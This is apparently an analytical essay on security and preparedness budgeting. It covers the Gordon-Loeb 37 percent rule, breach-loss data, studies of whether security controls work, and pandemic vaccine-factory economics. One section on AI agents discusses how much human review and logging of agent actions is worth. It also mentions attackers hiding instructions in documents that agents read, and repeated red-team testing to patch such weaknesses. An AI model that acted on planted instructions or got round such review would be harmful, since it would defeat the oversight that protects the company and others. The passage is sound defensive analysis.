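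S-shaped curves are a more practical worry. As Willemson notes, Kjell Hausken had already broken the bound with curves on which early spending achieves little and later spending much more. For example, a company that has introduced two-step login for half its staff may be about as easy to break into as before. Fixed costs have a similar effect, and Gordon and Loeb acknowledge that their result assumes there are none. If a company on the exponential curve with a vulnerability of 0.5 first had to pay $1 million to set up a security team, its optimal total spending would be $2.8 million, or 56 percent of the expected loss. The company would still come out about $0.8 million ahead, so a manager who enforced the 37 percent limit would be rejecting a good project.

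### Attackers who respond

Gordon and Loeb treat the probability of an attack as fixed, but a thief may study a company's defences before attacking. In *Attackers and Defenders in Cybersecurity and their Optimal Investment Decisions*, Ebel and Mitra (2023) let the attacker choose how many times to try. The company moves first and sets the probability s that a single attempt succeeds. The attacker observes s and keeps trying as long as another attempt is worth its cost.

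In one of their examples, a breach costs the company $100,000 and earns the attacker $70,000, and each attempt costs the attacker $3,500. The company's defences follow a power curve with α at one per $10,000 and β at 1.1, and a single attempt initially has a 50 percent chance of success. If the company spends nothing, the attacker's best plan is about four attempts, which succeed 93 percent of the time. Gordon and Loeb's formula, applied to an expected loss of $50,000, recommends spending $12,500, which lowers the chance per attempt to 20 percent. But the attacker then makes nearly seven attempts and still succeeds 78 percent of the time, so the company gains only about $2,000 after paying for its defences.

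The company does much better by spending about $73,000, which brings the chance of a breach per attempt below 5 percent. An attempt is then worth less than the $3,500 it costs, so the attacker gives up. Ebel and Mitra call this sum the price of deterrence, and it is more than the whole $50,000. Counting the attacker's repeated attempts raises the undefended company's expected loss to about $93,000, but 37 percent of that is only about $34,000, less than half the price of deterrence. The rule fails here because modest spending mostly prompts the attacker to make more attempts, and the probability of a breach reaches zero only once the company has paid for full deterrence. Ebel and Mitra conclude that a company may rationally spend almost as much as a breach would cost it.

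The best budget can also drop abruptly as vulnerability rises. Once a single attempt would initially succeed about 65 percent of the time, deterrence costs more than $95,000, which is roughly what the undefended company expects to lose. Beyond that point, the company should spend nothing or, at very high vulnerabilities, a small amount. Ebel and Mitra find that the best decision is always to pay for full deterrence, spend something less, or spend nothing. The attacker in their model is fully informed and cares only about money, so the exact switching points are not a guide for a real company. A spying government, for example, may keep trying long after a thief would have stopped.

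Spending may also discourage attacks. Kanta Matsuura extended Gordon and Loeb's model so that spending lowers the probability of an attack as well as its chance of success. For the information with a vulnerability of 0.99, the best budget was zero. If the probability of an attack starts at 0.5 and also halves with every million dollars spent, the best budget rises to $2.8 million, even though the money hardly affects whether an attack succeeds.

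### Security that comes in steps

In December 2025, Japan's economy ministry announced a scheme that gives companies a security rating of three, four or five stars. *Analyzing Investment Incentives under METI's New Rating System* (Kanai and Matsuura, 2026) explains that a company can declare that it meets the three-star standard, but a security expert must confirm this, while four stars require certification by an outside body. Five stars are for areas such as defence and critical infrastructure. Large buyers can consult a public register of the ratings when they choose suppliers.

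The scheme replaces a continuous range of spending levels with four options, including no rating. A company that spends slightly less than the three-star standard requires gets no rating, so, as with any protection sold in large units, it has to compare the total costs and benefits of each option. Those benefits now include sales as well as avoided losses. As more buyers insist on a rating, unrated suppliers lose business and four-star suppliers gain some. A company could reasonably spend more than its entire expected loss from breaches to keep its customers.

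Kanai and Matsuura find that companies seek three stars, the lowest rating, mainly to avoid exclusion from the market, and four stars mainly to win new orders. In their simulations, generous subsidies for three stars can make that rating such a good bargain that companies stop there. Kanai and Matsuura call this the checkbox compliance trap. A government that wants more four-star suppliers may do better to subsidise the step from three stars to four.

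### Losses that fall on customers and suppliers

Breaches also harm people outside the company. Customers may face fraud after their data leaks, and an attacker may use a small supplier's systems to reach a larger firm. Economists call such losses externalities. In *Investing in Cybersecurity*, Gordon, Loeb and Zhou add the outsiders' losses to the company's own. The best budget for society is then at most 37 percent of the combined expected loss, for the same curves as before.

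The best budget grows more slowly than the losses. Suppose a breach at the company with a vulnerability of 0.5 and a loss of $10 million would also cost outsiders $10 million. On the exponential curve, the best budget for everyone together is $2.8 million instead of $1.8 million, because doubling the loss justifies exactly one more halving of the risk. On the power curve, it is $2.2 million instead of $1.2 million. If outsiders stood to lose $90 million, the best budget would be $5.1 million on the exponential curve and $6.1 million on the power curve. Both exceed the company's own expected loss of $5 million, so the company's interests alone could not justify them.

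Lelarge studies companies on a shared network, where one firm's infected computers can infect another's. Each firm's protection lowers the risk to the others, but it cannot charge them for this, and in his model firms always invest too little. Better security at other firms may also weaken a firm's reason to invest, because their protection already lowers its risk. In other cases, protection is worth buying only once enough other firms have it, so all of them may stay unprotected while each waits for the rest. Telling each firm to follow the 37 percent rule would not solve either problem.

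### AI-driven attacks and AI agents

Gordon, Loeb and Zhou restated the rule in 2026, arguing that AI has made cyberattacks more frequent and more damaging. According to Maryland Smith Research's *Smith Researchers Produce New Framework for Smarter Cybersecurity Budgeting* (2026), an account from their university, they keep the 37 percent limit and advise companies to update the probability of an attack, the potential loss and the effectiveness of spending as conditions change. They also list eight difficulties in setting a budget, including that companies can't see the savings from attacks that never happened, and that finance officers control the money while security officers are held responsible for breaches.

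The effect of AI on the best budget depends on which input it changes. Suppose again that the company is on the exponential curve, with a best budget of $1.8 million. If AI doubles the loss from a breach, the budget should rise to $2.8 million. If AI instead helps attackers so that each dollar of defence works half as well, the budget should fall to $1.6 million, although the company is worse off. If both happen, it should rise to $3.6 million. The 37 percent limit stays at $1.8 million in the second case and doubles to $3.7 million in the other two, so a company that tracked only the limit would miss the fall in the second case and the gap between the other two.

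Companies also need to protect their own AI systems. In the model of *The Security Cost of Intelligence* (2026), the best defence budget is zero until the system's capability multiplied by the size of the loss passes a threshold. Above the threshold, the budget grows with the square root of that product. The power curve with β = 1 gives the same pattern. Quadrupling a system's capability, so that the product rises from four to sixteen times the threshold, triples the best budget.

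Darapaneni, Padmaja K and Gnana Chaithra D (2026), in *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI*, apply Gordon and Loeb's result to the cost of controlling AI agents, systems that act on a company's behalf by placing orders, sending messages or moving money. They recommend that a company limit its spending on human reviewers, automatic cut-offs and records of the agents' actions to a third of the expected harm from those actions.

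A model in the same book conflicts with this limit. In it, a company decides what share of an agent's actions people should review. Unreviewed errors compound, so the harm per unreviewed action grows with the share that nobody checks. In the medium-stakes example, a single unreviewed action causes expected harm equal to 0.8 times the cost of reviewing it, but if nobody reviewed anything, the harm per action would rise to twice the cost of a review. The best policy is to review about 92 percent of actions, which costs 46 percent of the harm expected with no review and so exceeds the one-third limit. In the low-stakes example, the best policy is to review 22 percent of actions, which costs 30 percent of the harm expected with no review and is within the limit.

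The bound fails in the medium-stakes case for the reason Willemson identified. Reviewing every action removes all the harm at a finite price, and each further dollar of review removes a growing percentage of the remaining harm. The model generously assumes that reviewers catch every error, and Darapaneni and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has measured its inputs. But a company has no better grounds for assuming the log-convex curve that the bound requires.

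Two other assumptions look weak for agents. Reviewers cannot trace an error without a record of what the agent read and did, and building that record is a fixed cost, which raises the share that a company can justify spending. Much of the harm also falls on others, so a limit based on the company's own losses would be too low. In the book's example, an agent misreads a supplier's web page and places forty wrong orders before anyone notices, which disrupts the supplier and its rivals and may endanger workers if the goods are safety-critical.

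Agents also face attackers who adapt, for instance by hiding instructions in a document that the agent will read. *Defensive Sufficiency in a Stackelberg Model of AI Security* (Majumdar and Chavan, 2026) examines when repeated testing and repair can remove the weaknesses such attackers exploit. Suppose that every round of testing has at least a probability ε of finding a given weakness, and that repairs work and last. The probability that the weakness survives t rounds is then at most (1 − ε)^t. If each round costs the same, this upper bound falls exponentially with spending, and the 37 percent rule holds for exponential curves.

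These conditions are hard to meet, however, because further training can undo earlier repairs, and longer conversations and new tools make new attacks possible. Majumdar and Chavan show that if the set of possible attacks keeps growing, testing can eventually close each gap and still leave some gap open at every moment. A company in that position has to keep spending just to hold its risk steady. Gordon and Loeb's model leaves out this cost because it covers only a single period.

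## What is known about breach losses and the effect of security controls

The data for setting cybersecurity budgets are poor, especially on how well security controls work. In 2024, American government auditors criticized the national cybersecurity strategy for lacking measures of results. The White House's cyber office replied that such measures "do not currently exist in the cybersecurity field in general", according to the Atlantic Council's *Counting the costs*.

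### Typical breaches and average breaches

The best-known figure for the cost of a breach is the global average in IBM's *Cost of a Data Breach Report 2026* (2026), a record $4.99 million. Such averages can leave out the largest breaches. IBM's *Cost of a Data Breach Report 2025* (2025) covered 600 organisations whose breaches exposed between 2,960 and 113,620 records. By comparison, Yahoo's 2013 breach involved nearly 3 billion accounts.

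In wider collections of losses, the average breach loss is much larger than the typical one. The Cyentia Institute's *Information Risk Insights Study* (2025) analysed public records from 2015 to 2024 and found a median loss of $603,000 and a mean of $14 million, with one loss in twenty above $32 million. Verizon's *2026 Breach Impact Study* (2026) covers about 38,000 American insurance claims and gives a median of $83,000, with one claim in forty above $5 million. Verizon does not publish the exact mean, which it says runs to seven figures, because it thinks averages mislead. Its figures are also lower bounds, since insurers do not pay for damage to reputation or for losses above the policy limit.

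A budget limit depends heavily on whether it is calculated from the median or the mean loss. The Cyentia Institute estimates that a typical firm had a 9.3 percent chance of a significant incident in 2024. Multiplying this by the mean loss gives an expected loss of $1.3 million a year, and the 37 percent limit is then about $480,000. With the median loss, the limit would be about $21,000. Expected loss requires the mean, so the second limit is wrong, even if the median describes a typical incident well. But the first is also wrong for most firms, because large companies' losses dominate the mean. One loss in twenty exceeds $266 million at companies with more than $10 billion in revenue, compared with $9.1 million at firms with less than $100 million.

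A few events account for much of total losses. In ransomware attacks, which lock a victim's files and demand payment, the average loss is $5.3 million and the largest is above $500 million, more than 94 times the average (Insurance Journal, 2026). The Cyentia Institute's earlier *Information Risk Insights Study* (2020) covers 103 extreme incidents from 2015 to 2019. NotPetya, a destructive program that spread around the world in 2017, caused $3.5 billion of damage, nearly a fifth of the study's total losses.

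Eling, Ibragimov and Ning (2023), in *Time dynamics of cyber risk*, estimated how quickly losses become rarer as they grow. In most of their data, the decline is so slow that the average loss is infinite. Suppose a loss ten times as large is only six times as rare. Losses between $10 million and $100 million then add more to the expected loss than those between $1 million and $10 million, each higher band adds more still, and the total grows without limit. A single company's expected loss is finite because the company cannot lose more than it owns. But the average of past losses is a poor guide to it, since one new event can change that average substantially.

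Records of losses are also incomplete. Eling and colleagues knew the financial loss for only about 5,800 of some 111,000 incidents. They found no significant change in the size of losses over the two decades to 2020. But the Cyentia Institute, using a later version of the same database, found that the median loss rose fifteenfold between 2008 and 2024. The causes of losses can also shift quickly. Cybersecurity Dive reports that breaches at vendors caused 34 percent of one insurer's losses in the first half of 2025 and 2.3 percent a year later.

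### Why firms with more controls report more attacks

Measuring the effect of protection is harder still. The most informative attempt, *Empirically Evaluating the Effect of Security Precautions on Cyber Incidents* by Gandal, Moore and colleagues, uses a survey that Israel's Central Bureau of Statistics sent in 2020 to 2,500 private firms with more than ten employees. Answering was compulsory, and 2,020 firms replied. They reported which of 20 controls, or protective measures, they used and whether they had handled a cyberattack in the past year. The paper analyses the 993 firms that knew of a 2017 government directive on cybersecurity. These firms had 15 controls on average, and 46 percent had handled an attack.

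In the raw data, each additional security control was associated with a 2.3 percentage point higher chance of an incident among firms of similar size, industry and internet use. The chance was 9.5 points higher for firms with all six basic controls: strong passwords, prompt updates, two-factor authentication, malware detection, encryption, and software that its maker still supports. Gandal and colleagues offer two explanations. Firms often buy controls after an attack, and the survey did not record when they bought them. Firms that attract attackers also have more reason to protect themselves.

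Hajizada, Itzhaki and colleagues found direct evidence for the first explanation in *The Impact of Ransomware Attacks on Security Portfolios* (2026). They matched 102 American organisations hit by ransomware in 2019 or 2020 with 102 others of similar size in the same industries. In 2018 both groups had about 2.4 security products each. By 2022 the victims had 6.5 and the others 5.1, and the victims' products also covered a wider range of security tasks. A researcher who looked only at 2022 would have found that better-equipped organisations were more likely to have been attacked.

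Gandal and colleagues dealt with this by using an instrumental variable, a factor that changes how many controls a firm has but has no other connection with its chance of an incident. Comparing firms that differ in this factor can then show what the controls do, much as comparing randomly assigned groups shows what a treatment does in a medical trial. Their instrument was whether a firm said it had fully implemented the 2017 directive, as 384 of the 993 did. The directive came out about two years before the period in which the survey counted incidents, so these firms had probably adopted more controls before that period began.

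The estimate divides the difference in firms' incident rates by the difference in their controls. After adjusting for other characteristics, firms that implemented the directive had 1.24 more controls than the rest and were 15 percentage points more likely to have all six basic ones. The published coefficients imply that their incident rate was also about 6 points lower. Dividing that difference by 1.24 gives a reduction of roughly 5 points per control, and dividing it by 0.15 gives a reduction of 38 points for having all six.

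For the riskiest firms, which are large, earn high revenues, sell online and use cloud services, having all six basic controls cuts the chance of an incident from 80 to 42 percent. Having 18 controls instead of 13 cuts it from 81 to 58 percent.

### How far to trust the Israeli estimate

These figures are imprecise. The 95 percent confidence interval for the effect of the six basic controls runs from a reduction of about 81 points to an increase of 5. Gandal and colleagues can reject the null hypothesis at the 5 percent level only with a one-sided test, where that hypothesis includes harmful effects as well as no effect.

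The model also subtracts the same 38 points from every firm's probability for having all six controls. A firm with none of the characteristics that raise risk starts at 26 percent, so it would end at minus 12 percent. For the comparison of 13 and 18 controls, Gandal and colleagues also tried a model that keeps probabilities between zero and one. In that model, the riskiest firms' probability fell from 76 to 58 percent, a drop of 18 points instead of 23.

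Whether the instrument is valid matters more. Gandal and colleagues treat full implementation of the directive as a sign of vigilance and assume that vigilance prevents incidents only by leading firms to adopt more controls. But a vigilant firm probably also trains its staff, watches its network and fixes faults sooner. If so, the estimated effect of the six controls includes the benefits of good management. Among firms that had all six, 47 percent of those that implemented the directive had an incident, compared with 65 percent of the others. Gandal and colleagues attribute the gap to timing, since the second group may have bought its controls after an attack, but a direct benefit from vigilance would produce the same gap.

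Some firms may have implemented the directive because they had been attacked, which would bias the estimate in the opposite direction by making implementation look less useful than it is. Gandal and colleagues acknowledge this and conclude that their estimate is, if anything, too small. That would be true if this were the only flaw in the instrument, but we cannot tell from the survey whether this bias outweighs the effect of vigilance. The study is reasonable evidence that controls help, but it is weak evidence of how much.

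The survey counted attempted attacks that a security team had to handle as well as successful ones, and only about a tenth of the firms with an incident reported any harm. If controls prevent harmful and harmless incidents in the same proportion, a reduction of 38 percentage points in incidents means a reduction of 3.8 points in harmful ones. That is worth about $23,000 a year to the firm at the Cyentia Institute's median loss and about $530,000 at its mean loss. Gandal and colleagues do not estimate what the controls cost, so their study does not show whether the controls are worth buying.

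### Hospitals, listed companies and insurance claims

Research on American hospitals also shows that the effect of security investment can depend on its timing. As Gandal and colleagues recount, Angst and co-workers found in 2017 that hospitals that invested more in security had more breaches. Kwon and Johnson had earlier separated investments made before a first breach from those made afterwards, and found that hospitals that invested early were less likely to be breached later. Gorkhali, Chowdhury and Diouf (2025), in *Does Strategically Aligned Investment in Cybersecurity Systems Reduce Data Breach?*, used 24,587 observations from 2013 to 2017 and found no significant effect of security investment overall. Investment did tend to reduce breaches at hospitals that had joined a network for exchanging patient records, which gives attackers more ways in.

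Li and co-workers followed 311 listed American companies for eight years and measured their security awareness by how often security terms appeared in their official filings. They concluded that overall investment in computer systems, by companies that understood the available countermeasures, protected more comprehensively than security spending alone. This makes a security budget harder to define. Replacing an old system may lower a company's risk more than buying another product to guard it, yet only the second purchase would appear as security spending.

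There is even less evidence that individual products work. *Digital Adoption and Cyber Security* (2025) analysed a survey of Canadian businesses and found no significant link between any single protective technology and incidents. Large firms were 5.7 percentage points more likely than small firms to have an incident. The analysis of technologies does not separate controls bought before an incident from those bought after it, so it may hide a real benefit.

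*Evidence-based cybersecurity policy?* (Woods and Seymour, 2023) reviewed 18 studies that compare controls with real incidents, eleven of them produced by industry. The two measures with the most consistent support were reducing the number of ways into a network, for example by closing unused connections, and installing security updates quickly. Both are mostly routine work by a company's own staff. Woods and Seymour found this reassuring because the insurers and security firms behind many of the studies had little to gain from recommending measures they could not sell.

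Microsoft found that multi-factor authentication, which requires a second proof of identity at login, cut the risk of compromise for individual accounts by 99 percent. But when the insurance broker Marsh compared eleven controls across whole companies, multi-factor authentication had the weakest association with fewer claims. Woods and Seymour suggest that companies may apply it unevenly, or that Marsh's clients may face more skilled attackers. They conclude that how a company runs a control seems to matter more than whether it has one.

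Companies with multi-factor authentication were also less likely to pay a ransom after an attack (69 percent paid, against 81 percent of the others), though the control does not help a company restore its files. Using it is probably a sign of a well-run company, which makes its own effect hard to isolate, as with vigilance in Israel. None of the 18 studies was a randomised trial.

The benefit of security controls also depends on how well protected a company already is. *Measuring likelihood in cybersecurity* (2025) compares incidents at 15 organisations before and after they adopted a set of controls. Incidents fell by 35 percent on average, but by only 4 to 9 percent at the four financial firms, which already had strong protection. There was no comparison group, so some of the decline may have happened anyway. The pattern still fits diminishing returns, and a bank that budgeted for the average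 result would expect a reduction several times too large.

### Budgeting for protection that may not work

A company can include this doubt in the calculation. Suppose that a protection works as expected with probability q and otherwise does nothing. Let p be the probability of a loss before any spending and V the value at risk, and let working protection reduce the risk exponentially at rate k. Spending x then lowers the expected loss by q·p·V·(1 − e^(−kx)). The marginal return is q·k·p·V·e^(−kx), and setting it equal to one gives the best budget,

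x\* = ln(q·k·p·V)/k,

or zero if q·k·p·V is one or less.

In the earlier example, a company has a 10 percent chance of losing $100 million and each $2 million spent halves the remaining risk, so k is about 0.35 per million dollars. If the company is sure that the protection works (q = 1), it should spend $3.6 million. If q is 0.5, every dollar is expected to achieve half as much, and the company should spend $1.6 million, which is less by $2 million, the cost of one halving. If q is 0.25, the first dollar removes only 87 cents of expected loss, so the company should spend nothing, as it should whenever q is below about 0.29.

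The 37 percent limit falls in proportion to q, from $3.7 million to $1.8 million when q is 0.5, but the best budget falls faster. A manager who cut the $3.6 million budget to a quarter would spend $0.9 million when the best budget is zero.

### When to test before buying

If the company could first find out whether the protection works, it would spend the full $3.6 million if it does and nothing if it doesn't. At q = 0.5, buying without a test has an expected gain of $0.53 million. With a conclusive test, the company has an even chance of gaining $3.53 million, which is an expected gain of $1.76 million. The company should therefore pay up to the difference, about $1.2 million, for the test. The table repeats the calculation for other values of q.

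| Probability that the protection works | Best budget without a test | Expected gain without a test | Most that a conclusive test is worth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | $3.3m | $2.8m | $0.3m |
| 0.5 | $1.6m | $0.5m | $1.2m |
| 0.25 | zero | zero | $0.9m |
| 0.1 | zero | zero | $0.4m |

If the company thinks the protection has a 25 percent chance of working, it should not buy it, but it should pay up to $0.9 million to test whether it works. If the company is already 90 percent sure, a test is worth much less, because the company would probably buy the protection anyway.

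Testing takes time, and the company is exposed while it waits. Suppose that the 10 percent risk is spread evenly over five years and that protection lasts from purchase until the end of that period. At q = 0.5, even a free test has to finish within about two years, or the company would do better to spend $1.6 million at once. At q = 0.25, the company would otherwise buy nothing, so waiting adds no risk, and a very cheap test could be worthwhile even if it took three years. The same reasoning applies to delaying a purchase until other firms' experience shows whether a product works.

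Few companies could run a conclusive test of a security control on their own, because breaches are too rare. A trial that meets the usual statistical standards would need about 430 firms with the control and 430 without it for a year to detect a drop in the yearly chance of a breach from 10 to 5 percent. An insurer or a government could run such a trial by offering the control free to a randomly chosen half of the firms that apply.

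A single company can still test how a control affects frequent events, such as stolen passwords or late updates, by introducing it to its offices at different times, in random order. The results are weaker evidence about breaches, as the contrast between Microsoft's accounts and Marsh's companies shows. Such a test is worth less than the amounts in the table, and worth nothing if no likely result would change what the company buys.

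## Vaccine capacity for the next pandemic

Pandemics are too rare for any government to learn from its own record how much a given preparation helps. But engineers know roughly what a vaccine factory costs and how many doses it can make. In *Calculating the Costs and Benefits of Advance Preparations for Future Pandemics*, Glennerster, Snyder and Tan (2023) used such figures to work out whether the world should build vaccine factories before the next pandemic or wait until it starts. They estimated the expected loss from all future pandemics at $17.8 trillion, and the programme they propose would cost about 1 percent of that loss.

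### How often pandemics come

Severe pandemics are so rare that a record has to cover centuries to include several of them, but antibiotics and better hospitals have changed how often epidemics take hold over that time. Glennerster, Snyder and Tan therefore adopted a method from *Intensity and frequency of extreme novel epidemics* (Marani, Katul and colleagues, 2021). It takes the relative sizes of epidemics from the long record and their frequency from the most recent 20 years.

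Marani and colleagues listed 476 epidemics since 1600 and measured intensity as deaths per year per thousand people in the world at the time. They fitted their curve only to the 395 that occurred before the end of 1945 because they wanted to know how epidemics behave when medicine does not stop them. They had both a duration and a death toll for 182 of those 395.

About 62 percent of the epidemics had an intensity below 0.001, which is about 8,000 deaths a year in today's population. With the constants that Glennerster and colleagues use, the share of epidemics above a higher intensity i is

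0.38 × [1 + 1.41(i − 0.001)/0.0113]^(−0.71).

At high intensities this is a power law, in which each tenfold increase in intensity divides the frequency by the same factor, here about five. The frequency of high tides falls much faster with height, so nobody has to plan for a surge ten times as high as the one in 1953.

Seven of the most recent 20 years had a detectable new epidemic, so the yearly probability of an epidemic above a given intensity is 7/20 of the share of epidemics that the formula puts above that intensity. COVID-19 had an intensity of about 0.32. The formula puts 2.7 percent of epidemics above that level, and 7/20 of 2.7 percent is just under 1 percent a year, or once in 105 years.

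Other estimates differ by a factor of about two. Marani and colleagues originally gave a return time of 59 years, and Glennerster, Snyder and Tan worked from a version corrected in 2023. A later chapter by Glennerster, Che and colleagues, *Investing in Vaccines to Mitigate Harm from COVID-19 and Future Pandemics*, cites a model of disease spread in which such a pandemic occurs at least once every 50 years. The term "COVID-sized" is also imprecise. An intensity of 0.32 matches the roughly 2.5 million deaths a year that countries reported, but the 2023 article also lists 21.3 million deaths over three years. That would be an intensity of about 0.9, which on the same curve occurs once in 215 years.

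### From deaths to $18 trillion

Glennerster, Snyder and Tan next estimate the cost of a pandemic of each intensity i, counting deaths, lost output and lost schooling. They value each death at $1.3 million, an estimate of the value of a statistical life worldwide (the same source gives $7.2 million for the United States). For lost output, they use the five pandemics of the past century or so that have a credible estimate, which are the 1918 flu, SARS, Ebola, Zika and COVID-19. A line fitted through these five points gives a yearly loss of 2.09 × i^0.46 percent of world output. They assume that lost schooling costs 72 cents for every dollar of lost output, because the cautious estimate for COVID-19 was $10 trillion of lost future earnings against $13.8 trillion of lost output.

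A year at COVID-19's intensity would then cost about $3.3 trillion in deaths, $1.2 trillion in output and $0.9 trillion in schooling. The output figure is probably too low, because the fitted line gives a loss of 1.2 percent of world output for such a year, while the article's data give 3.6 percent for COVID-19.

Multiplying the loss at each intensity by its probability and summing the results gives an expected loss of about $427 billion for the present year, including about 240,000 expected deaths. Losses grow by 1.6 percent a year as people get richer, and the discount rate is 4 percent, so their present value is $427 billion divided by 0.024, or $17.8 trillion. The article's headline figure of $712 billion a year is 4 percent of that total, which is the constant yearly sum with the same present value as the growing losses. Deaths account for 73 percent of the $712 billion.

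The total depends heavily on the discount rate. At 2 percent, dividing the $427 billion by 0.004 gives a present value of $107 trillion. At 6 percent, the present value is under $10 trillion. The number of deaths is also uncertain. The later chapter cites estimates of 720,000 expected deaths a year from influenza alone and 2.5 million from respiratory diseases. These are three and ten times the number of deaths used to calculate the $17.8 trillion.

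### What $60 billion would buy

The world took about two years after detecting COVID-19 to make enough vaccine for 70 percent of its people. According to Glennerster, Snyder and Tan, most of that time went to expanding production after the vaccines were approved. mRNA vaccines give the body's cells instructions for making a piece of the virus, and a factory can switch from one disease to another fairly quickly. At their peak, factories made 580 million doses of these vaccines a month. Even at that rate, making two doses each for 70 percent of humanity would take about 19 months.

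The proposed programme would bring this down to six months by building capacity in advance for 24 billion courses a year. A third of the capacity would make mRNA vaccines, at $1.50 for each course of yearly capacity, and the rest would use older methods at $3.00. Building it all would cost $60 billion. The equipment wears out or becomes obsolete at 8 percent a year, so maintaining the capacity would cost about $5 billion a year.

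The capacity is 24 billion courses a year for a world of eight billion people because the factories have to start before anyone knows which vaccines will work. In the model, 30 percent of a technology's capacity is making a successful vaccine on the day of approval. Another 40 percent can switch to one after two months for mRNA and six months for the other methods, and the last 30 percent is useless in that pandemic. There is also a 30 percent chance that only one of the two technologies works, and a 20 percent chance that neither does.

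Glennerster, Snyder and Tan compare the programme with waiting, and they make waiting fairly effective. A world that waits still builds factories at full speed once a pandemic begins, but shortages of equipment and skilled staff limit it to 4.5 billion courses a year, and it pays much more for each. The programme reaches the 70 percent target about seven months sooner. It avoids an expected $785 billion of losses in the next significant pandemic, compared with $246 billion for waiting. After subtracting the income from renting out idle factories, it costs $50 billion in present value, against $15 billion for waiting. The gain is therefore $539 billion in avoided losses for an extra $35 billion, or $504 billion net. (The article's text gives the extra cost as $27 billion, but only $35 billion fits its other totals.)

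### One percent of the expected loss

At the article's 4 percent discount rate, spending $5 billion a year forever has a present value of $125 billion. With the initial $60 billion, the total is $185 billion, or 1.04 percent of the $17.8 trillion expected loss. The expected-loss rule would allow a budget almost a hundred times larger, and even the 37 percent limit from cybersecurity would allow $6.6 trillion.

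Glennerster, Snyder and Tan set the size of the programme without using the $17.8 trillion. They chose a target of vaccinating 70 percent of the world in six months, calculated how many factories that would take, and multiplied by the price of a factory. They used expected loss only afterwards, to check whether the programme was worth its cost. The check covered only the next pandemic at least half as intense as COVID-19, which on their curve comes about once in 65 years and has an expected loss of $8.4 trillion. An extra $35 billion of spending breaks even if it reduces that loss by 0.4 percent, and they estimate a reduction of 6.4 percent.

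A simple calculation shows why factories run into diminishing returns. Suppose that N people need vaccinating and the factories make z courses a month, so the campaign lasts N/z months. Doubling z halves the campaign, and doubling it again saves only half as many months as the first doubling did. If each unit of monthly capacity costs c over its lifetime, and each month of delay costs an expected h, the total to minimise is

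cz + hN/z,

and the best capacity is z\* = √(hN/c). The expected loss affects the answer only through h, and only under the square root. If pandemics became four times as costly, the world should build twice as many factories. If factories became four times as expensive, it should build half as many.

Returns also fall in the full model, but more slowly than in this sketch. The table shows the results for three programme sizes. The last column divides each increase in net gain by the extra money spent up front.

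| Advance capacity (courses a year) | Cost up front | Net gain over waiting | Net gain per further dollar up front |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 billion | $30bn | $303bn | $10.10 |
| 24 billion | $60bn | $504bn | $6.70 |
| 45 billion | $113bn | $705bn | $3.80 |

By these figures, the proposed programme is too small. Glennerster, Snyder and Tan stopped at 24 billion courses because they doubted that governments would pay for more, and because a larger order might drive up the price of factories, a price the model holds constant. Yet even the largest programme in the table would cost about 2 percent of the expected loss, including upkeep.

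The conclusion that the programme is worth buying is hard to overturn by changing one input at a time. For waiting to be the better choice, the probability of a pandemic would have to be 20 times lower, or the share of harm left for vaccines to prevent would have to fall from 50 percent to 3 percent. Even if every death were valued at zero, preventing the losses in output and schooling would still justify the cost.

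### Who would pay

No drug company would build this capacity for its own profit. COVID-19 vaccines sold for $6 to $40, while the capacity to make one more course per year was worth about $5,800 to society in early 2021. Companies also gain little from speed when a dose sells for the same price in March as in September. Most of the benefit goes to the rest of society, so a company that counted only its own gains would set a much smaller budget.

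The same is true between countries, but to a lesser degree. A country that already has its own factories does not compete for scarce equipment during a pandemic, and once its own people are safe it can make vaccines for others. Glennerster, Snyder and Tan therefore expect countries to invest too little without an agreement. But a large country would still gain from acting alone. They estimate that a programme covering only the United States would leave it $61 billion, or $183 per person, better off than waiting. For Brazil the gain would be $15 billion, or $70 per person.

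### How much depends on the rarest pandemics

As with cyber losses, each tenfold band of pandemic intensity adds more to the expected loss than the band below it, in this case about twice as many deaths. The series must have a cutoff because deaths cannot exceed the population, and the choice of cutoff has a large effect on the total.

In their main estimate, Glennerster, Snyder and Tan cap pandemic severity at 17.8 deaths per thousand people a year, the highest credible figure for the 1918 flu, and treat anything worse as equally severe. The table applies their curve to today's population, first with this cap and then with no limit short of human extinction.

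| Deaths per thousand people a year | Deaths a year today | Yearly chance of this band or worse | Share of expected deaths, with cut-off | Share of expected deaths, no cut-off |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| below 0.1 | under 0.8 million | | 7% | 3% |
| 0.1 to 1 | 0.8 to 8 million | 1 in 47 | 16% | 7% |
| 1 to 10 | 8 to 79 million | 1 in 230 | 32% | 13% |
| 10 to 100 | 79 to 790 million | 1 in 1,200 | 45% | 26% |
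| above 100 | over 790 million | 1 in 6,000 | none | 51% |

Even with the cut-off, pandemics expected once in 1,200 years account for nearly half of the expected deaths. Without it, half comes from pandemics that would kill more than a tenth of humanity each year, far more than any in the four centuries of data. In a conference abstract, Marani and colleagues extended the curve further and estimated that a pandemic killing most people would recur in less than 12,000 years on average, which no record can confirm or refute.

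The headline annual loss depends heavily on the cut-off. It is $494 billion if the cut-off is halved, $836 billion if it is doubled, and nearly $1.5 trillion if there is none. The programme costs $60 billion up front in every case.

Cirillo and Taleb (2020), in *Tail Risk of Contagious Diseases*, object to any planning based on averages. They collected 72 epidemics since 429 BC that each killed more than 1,000 people. The median death toll was 76,000, but the mean was 4.9 million because a few plagues account for most of the deaths. On their fitted curve, which falls even more slowly than that of Marani and colleagues, an epidemic ten times as deadly is only about four times as rare. Without a cap on deaths, such a curve has an infinite mean, so they used a transformation that limits deaths to the world's population. For epidemics that kill more than 200,000 people, this gave a mean of 20.1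 million deaths, compared with 13.9 million in the historical record.

They conclude that the average of past pandemics understates the danger, and that policy should be based on the extremes. They cite the Dutch, who studied the highest sea levels rather than the average when building their dikes. That is true, but van Dantzig also needed the price of a metre of dike. Similarly, a government needs to know more than how bad a pandemic could be to decide how many factories to build.

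Their statistics are also open to dispute. Corral (2020), in *Scientific comment on "Tail risk of contagious diseases"*, reanalysed the same 72 epidemics and questioned whether they follow a power law. In *Moments of undersampled distributions* (Corral, 2024), he accepted the power law for the sake of argument and varied only how it ends near the size of the world's population. The mean death toll for epidemics with more than 200,000 deaths ranged from 2.7 million to 29.9 million across these versions, and the data were not enough to tell which version was right. The highest figure comes from a version in which about one in 700 of these large epidemics kills everyone, which alone adds 11 million to the mean.

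An elevenfold range is a serious problem for setting a budget from the expected loss, but it matters much less for the vaccine programme. Even if vaccines did nothing in any pandemic worse than 10 deaths per thousand a year, the programme would still avoid about $270 billion in losses, roughly half the original total, at an extra cost of $35 billion. Pandemics ranging from half as intense as COVID-19 to somewhat worse than the 1918 flu can therefore justify building the factories, and there are at least some data on pandemics in that range.

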